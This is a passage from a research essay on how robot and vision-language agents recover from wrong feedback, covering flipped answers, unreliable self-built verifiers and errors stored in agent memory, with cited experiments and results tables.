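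A wrong diagnosis is therefore harmless if the advice attached to it still fits the task. Two other features of the experiment limited the harm from wrong feedback. The final test was independent of the diagnosis, so a bad retry could not end the process with a false report of success. The model also wrote each program from scratch. When Aphale and Singh showed it the failed program and asked for an edit, recovery was only 21.4%, even with matched advice. They changed the instruction at the same time, so they can't tell which change caused the drop.

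Irrelevant advice can also do harm. In earlier tests with a different instruction, generic text of similar length lowered recovery by about 30 points compared with no advice. A stronger model may not need advice. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recovered the same 52 of 55 stacking failures with matched advice as with none.

#### What resetting the scene leaves out

Every retry started from the original scene, so these experiments don't test recovery from the state a failure leaves behind. A real robot that follows bad advice once may push the nut out of reach or jam it, and the next program has to start from there.

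*A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that its verifier identified about 90% to 100% of failures and that, in tasks with one robot, the system always produced a valid new plan. The robot still couldn't always carry out the plan, for example after a structure of blocks had collapsed. RoboVerify's agent started from the scene left after a failure, but nobody deliberately gave it wrong feedback. No test seems to combine deliberately wrong feedback with recovery from the scene it leaves behind.

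### One flipped answer

*AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) contains the most direct test of a single wrong signal, though the task is image identification and involves no robot. A VLM receives a gallery of similar dresses and has to find the one that a second program, the oracle, has secretly chosen. The VLM may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about details such as the neckline.

Wang and Mahjoubfar took dialogues in which the model had found the right dress with good evidence. They reversed one randomly chosen answer, kept everything before it, and let the model continue from there.

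| Model | Still found the right dress |
|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 37.4% |
| Gemma4-12B | 33.8% |
| Step3-VL-10B | 29.9% |

After one wrong answer, even the best model failed in about 41% of the cases it had previously solved. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation, because the model chose its remaining questions again. The ranking of the models is also less certain than it looks, because each started from a different set of solved dialogues and the weakest had solved few.

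The damage makes sense if the model eliminates candidates, because once a false "no" rules out the right dress, correct answers to later questions only narrow down the wrong ones. A safer method keeps every dress and counts how many answers each one contradicts. After one flipped answer, the right dress contradicts one answer. Another dress that differs from it on two questions may also contradict only one, which leaves a tie. If every other dress differs from it on at least three questions, the right dress always has the fewest contradictions.

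This matches the result from Everitt and colleagues that tolerating one corrupt observer requires three observers in total. For the drawer robot, one report that "the middle drawer is closed" shouldn't rule out that drawer for the rest of the task. The robot needs enough separate evidence that later checks can overturn the report.

### Errors saved in memory

In the cases so far, a wrong verdict has harmed only the attempt it judged. Many robot agents also keep a memory of what worked. Li and colleagues describe how the verdict after each test leads either to a repair or to the program being added to a library that later programs reuse. A false positive can then affect tasks that the robot hasn't started yet.

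*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) documented the clearest case, the placement verifier from the audits that was wrong in 91% of its reports of success. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 had built the verifier for itself while practising in simulation without a judge. Only three of the episodes used to calibrate it were failures, and in all three nothing had moved, so the calibration couldn't show whether the verifier would recognise an object that had moved to the wrong place.

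The verifier's verdict was also the signal to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping. Every later session also reused the wrong verdict from memory.

The verifier may not account for the whole score gap between this run and the two runs without it, because repeated runs in this study often differed widely. Two repeated runs with another model scored 20.9 points apart.

False negatives can persist in memory too. Wang and colleagues let agents practise on real robot arms and examined all 116 tests in which the resulting programs failed or only partly succeeded. In 87 of them, the program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent itself had chosen, typically after a single incident during practice. One agent decided that the arm could reach no further than 0.49 metres with the gripper vertical. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56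 metres, but the program never did this and failed on the two scenes that needed the tilt.

After a false "not done", the drawer robot makes only one extra push, because another check follows. If the robot instead saves "this drawer can't be closed" as a rule, it does not check again, so the false negative goes uncorrected, just as a false positive would.

Other systems have had related problems with their memories. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a navigation agent that identified the wrong object, passed the final checks and stored the result. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), an agent that tightened nuts had saved positions from successful and stalled attempts that were only a few millimetres apart, so it could not reliably use them to tell the two outcomes apart.

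Memory can still help robots. When Hu and colleagues gave their planner a summary of ten earlier attempts, success on long tasks rose from 52% to 60%. Wang and colleagues found that a library's contents matter more than having one. On one set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with one it wrote itself and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5.

Wang and colleagues point out that their system never required the agent to recheck a saved lesson. Suppose the drawer robot once accepts a half-open drawer and saves the lesson that a gentle push is enough. It will then push gently every time, and the same camera-based verifier may approve each result. Running that verifier again before saving the lesson would probably repeat the mistake, but a reading from the joint sensor would expose it. A slow or resource-intensive check is more practical at this point, because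 a robot saves lessons much less often than it judges attempts.
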